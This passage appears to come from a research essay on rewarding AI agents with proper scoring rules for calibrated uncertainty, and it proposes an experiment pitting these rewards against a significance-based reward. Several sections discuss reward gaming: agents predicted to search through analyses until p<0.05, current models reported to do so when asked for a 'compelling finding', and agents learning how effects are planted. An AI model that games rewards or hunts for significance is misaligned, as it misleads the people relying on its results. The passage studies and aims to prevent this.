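Damani and colleagues tested the Brier version on Qwen2.5-7B, again without dividing by the spread. In one training set of factual questions, they had removed some of the paragraphs needed for the answers. A model trained only on correctness reached 63.0% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.37. Adding the calibration term gave 62.1% accuracy and an error of 0.03. On maths problems, the term reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy again barely changed.

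The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of question. On six datasets unlike the factual training set, the untrained model had an error of 0.40. Training only on correctness raised the error to 0.46, while training with the calibration term lowered it to 0.21, which is still large. An agent with well-calibrated estimates for school programmes might likewise be overconfident about drugs.

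Training with a proper score reduced calibration error more than instructions to analyse uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its calibration error on the factual questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they stopped the model trained with a proper score from writing such an analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

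### Scoring a distribution over ranges

Effect sizes are numbers, so a correct-or-wrong reward suits them only if the developer divides the scale into ranges. *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this by having GPT-OSS-20B read two programs for a graphics processor and give a probability to each of eight ranges for how much faster one would run than the other. The paper compared three rewards. The first gave a point if the range the model rated most likely was correct, and the other two added either a Brier term or a CRPS term for the whole distribution.

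Both combined rewards are strictly proper over the eight ranges. An honest report maximizes the expected correctness reward, and it is the only report that maximizes the expected Brier or CRPS term. The correctness reward alone is proper but not strictly proper, because any distribution that gives the most probability to the range the agent believes is most likely gets the same expected reward.

| Reward | Change in calibration error | Change in speed-up recovered (percentage points) | Change in average error of the speed-up |
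|---|---|---|---|
| correctness | −0.031 | −1.3 | +0.12 |
| correctness + CRPS | −0.025 | −1.1 | +0.10 |
| correctness + Brier | −0.106 | +2.1 | +0.13 |

"Speed-up recovered" measures how close a developer would get to the fastest program by running only the programs the model ranks highest. The original model's result on this measure had a standard deviation of 3.9 points across three repeats, so changes of one or two points may be noise. The Brier term improved calibration by much more than the variation between repeats, but still left an error of about 0.34, compared with 0.44 before training.

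Khan and colleagues expected CRPS to do better than Brier because it gives credit for near misses. But their CRPS term may have been too small to matter next to the full point for correctness. They divided CRPS by seven to keep it between 0 and 1, so a forecast that puts all its probability one range away from the truth loses 1/7 of a point, compared with a full point under their Brier term.

The average error in the estimated speed-up rose under all three rewards. This measure treats the model's most likely range as its estimate and scores it by absolute error, but the median is the estimate that minimizes expected absolute error. Some of the increase may therefore come from scoring the most likely range instead of the median.

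### Letting repeated answers form the distribution

A model can also express uncertainty implicitly, by giving several different estimates for the same question. Twelve estimates, for example, can serve as its distribution. Scoring each one by its squared error destroys this information, because the mean always has the lowest expected squared error, so training pulls all twelve towards it.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, reward the group as a whole. For K estimates x₁ to x_K and a later value y, the group's reward is

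−(1/K) · Σ |xₖ − y| + (1/(2K²)) · Σ Σ |xₖ − xⱼ|.

The group's reward is the negative of CRPS, with the K estimates as the reported distribution. Each estimate receives the difference between the group's reward with it and without it. Suppose a model's estimates for tutoring are 0.03, 0.04 and 0.08 SD, and the later value is 0.05. Squared error ranks 0.08 last, but under the group reward 0.04 and 0.08 each receive 0.0036, and 0.03 receives only 0.0011. The estimate of 0.08 gets more credit than 0.03 because it is the only one above the later value, while 0.03 adds little once 0.04 is in the group.

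Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in this way to predict the speed and memory use of programs and three properties of molecules. They sampled 12 estimates per question in training and 32 in testing, then applied the same correction for overall spread to every method. The coverage of 90% intervals was off by 0.03 on average with the group reward, 0.15 with ordinary fine-tuning on the correct values, and 0.42 with squared-error rewards. The group reward also gave more accurate estimates. For example, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings of program speed was 0.66 with the group reward and 0.61 with fine-tuning.

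The reward is only approximately proper. The double sum includes each estimate's distance from itself, which is always zero, so with 12 estimates the spread gets only 11/12 of the weight that CRPS requires. A model that maximized this reward exactly would never give estimates from the lowest or highest 4% of its belief distribution, and its 90% intervals would contain 82.5% of later values. Dividing the sum by 2K(K − 1) instead of 2K² would remove the bias. The correction that Park and colleagues applied before measuring coverage may have hidden most of this bias.

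With this approach, a data-analysis agent would have to run many complete analyses of each dataset. Miao and colleagues paid $1.68 per analysis, and at that price 32 runs would cost about $54. An agent trained to state a distribution needs only one run.

### Rewarding coverage and width directly

The developer could also reward the properties that statisticians usually check. Ye, Gong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* with TabCon, a model that reads a table of data and produces confidence intervals in a single step. The intervals estimate the average outcome for cases with given characteristics, such as the average score of pupils of a certain age and background. TabCon isn't a language model and doesn't write analysis code. Ye and colleagues trained it on simulated datasets, so they knew the true averages.

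TabCon first learns the distribution of its own estimation errors using a combination of the log score and CRPS. It has three versions of this distribution, a general one learned from all the simulated data, one mainly from cases in which the intervals had been too narrow, and one mainly from cases in which they had been too wide. A separate component, the router, sets the mix of the three for each dataset. Ye and colleagues trained the router by reinforcement learning on another 100,000 datasets. The reward favours short intervals and penalizes coverage that differs from the target, much more heavily when coverage is too low than when it is too high. It also penalizes coverage worse than the general version alone would give, and intervals whose two tails are very unequal.

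TabCon's 95% intervals contained the true value 95.3 to 96.5% of the time in four sets of tests. Intervals from the bootstrap, a standard resampling method, did so only 59 to 73% of the time. An existing model's intervals for individual outcomes contained the true average 97 to 99.5% of the time but were 13 to 148% longer than TabCon's.

This reward isn't proper as a whole, because overall coverage can be right while individual intervals are too wide or too narrow. The heavier penalty for too little coverage also favors slightly wider intervals, which would be consistent with the coverage results above 95%. The router can exploit these weaknesses only slightly, because it can only mix three existing distributions. A language model that writes its own intervals could combine very wide and very narrow ones, as in the earlier examples, so Winkler's interval score would be a safer reward for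 it.

Ye and colleagues argue that training with the log score and CRPS alone was not enough. Average coverage was close to the target but clearly too high or too low for some kinds of data, and reinforcement learning reduced these errors. But this last stage also forced the router to ignore at least one of the three distributions, a change they consider crucial for coverage, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

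### How to test it against a significance-based reward

None of these studies trained an agent to analyse data and compared a reward for scored effect estimates with a reward for significance. A direct test could train copies of one open model on the same datasets, with the same tools and compute limit. One group of copies would earn a point for a headline p-value below 0.05. A second would report a mean and an SD for the effect and earn the log score. A third would earn a point only if the p-value stayed below 0.05 after a correction for the agent's search. Comparing the third group with the second would show whether correcting the p-value works as well as replacing it.

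The training data could be real school records with planted effects, many of them zero. Because the true effects are known, replication noise can't obscure the training signal. Each dataset should include several outcomes and follow-up dates, so that an agent can search among them if that raises its score. The question should name one outcome and date in advance, so that every estimate has a single correct target. To keep one bug from dominating a group, the developer should not divide by the spread, and should let agents trained on the log score include a small chance of a coding error in their reports.

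The significance-based reward would probably quickly teach the agent to search through analyses for one that succeeds. If an honest analysis of the tutoring data succeeds 8% of the time, about half of all groups of eight answers contain at least one success, and the algorithm reinforces whatever produced it. An agent that tries ten analyses succeeds up to 56% of the time, so most of those successes would come from searching.

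After training, every copy should analyse new datasets under the same instructions and report an estimate with its uncertainty. The evaluator would compare log scores, coverage, exaggeration of small effects and the number of analyses each agent ran. The largest differences can be detected with few test datasets. With about 17 datasets whose effects are known, an agent that shrinks its estimates correctly would have an average log score two standard errors above that of an agent that takes its estimates at face value. Separate training runs matter more than additional test datasets, since Turtel and colleagues saw a small lead reverse when they repeated their training.

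Two further tests would show what the agents had learned. Asking for a "compelling finding" led several current models to search for significance, so the evaluator could make the same request of all the agents and see whether the log-score agents do the same. The evaluator could also give them trials whose large replications were published after the model's training cutoff. If the log-score agents did well on planted effects but no better than the others on real trials, they would probably have learned how the developer plants effects rather than how to estimate effects.
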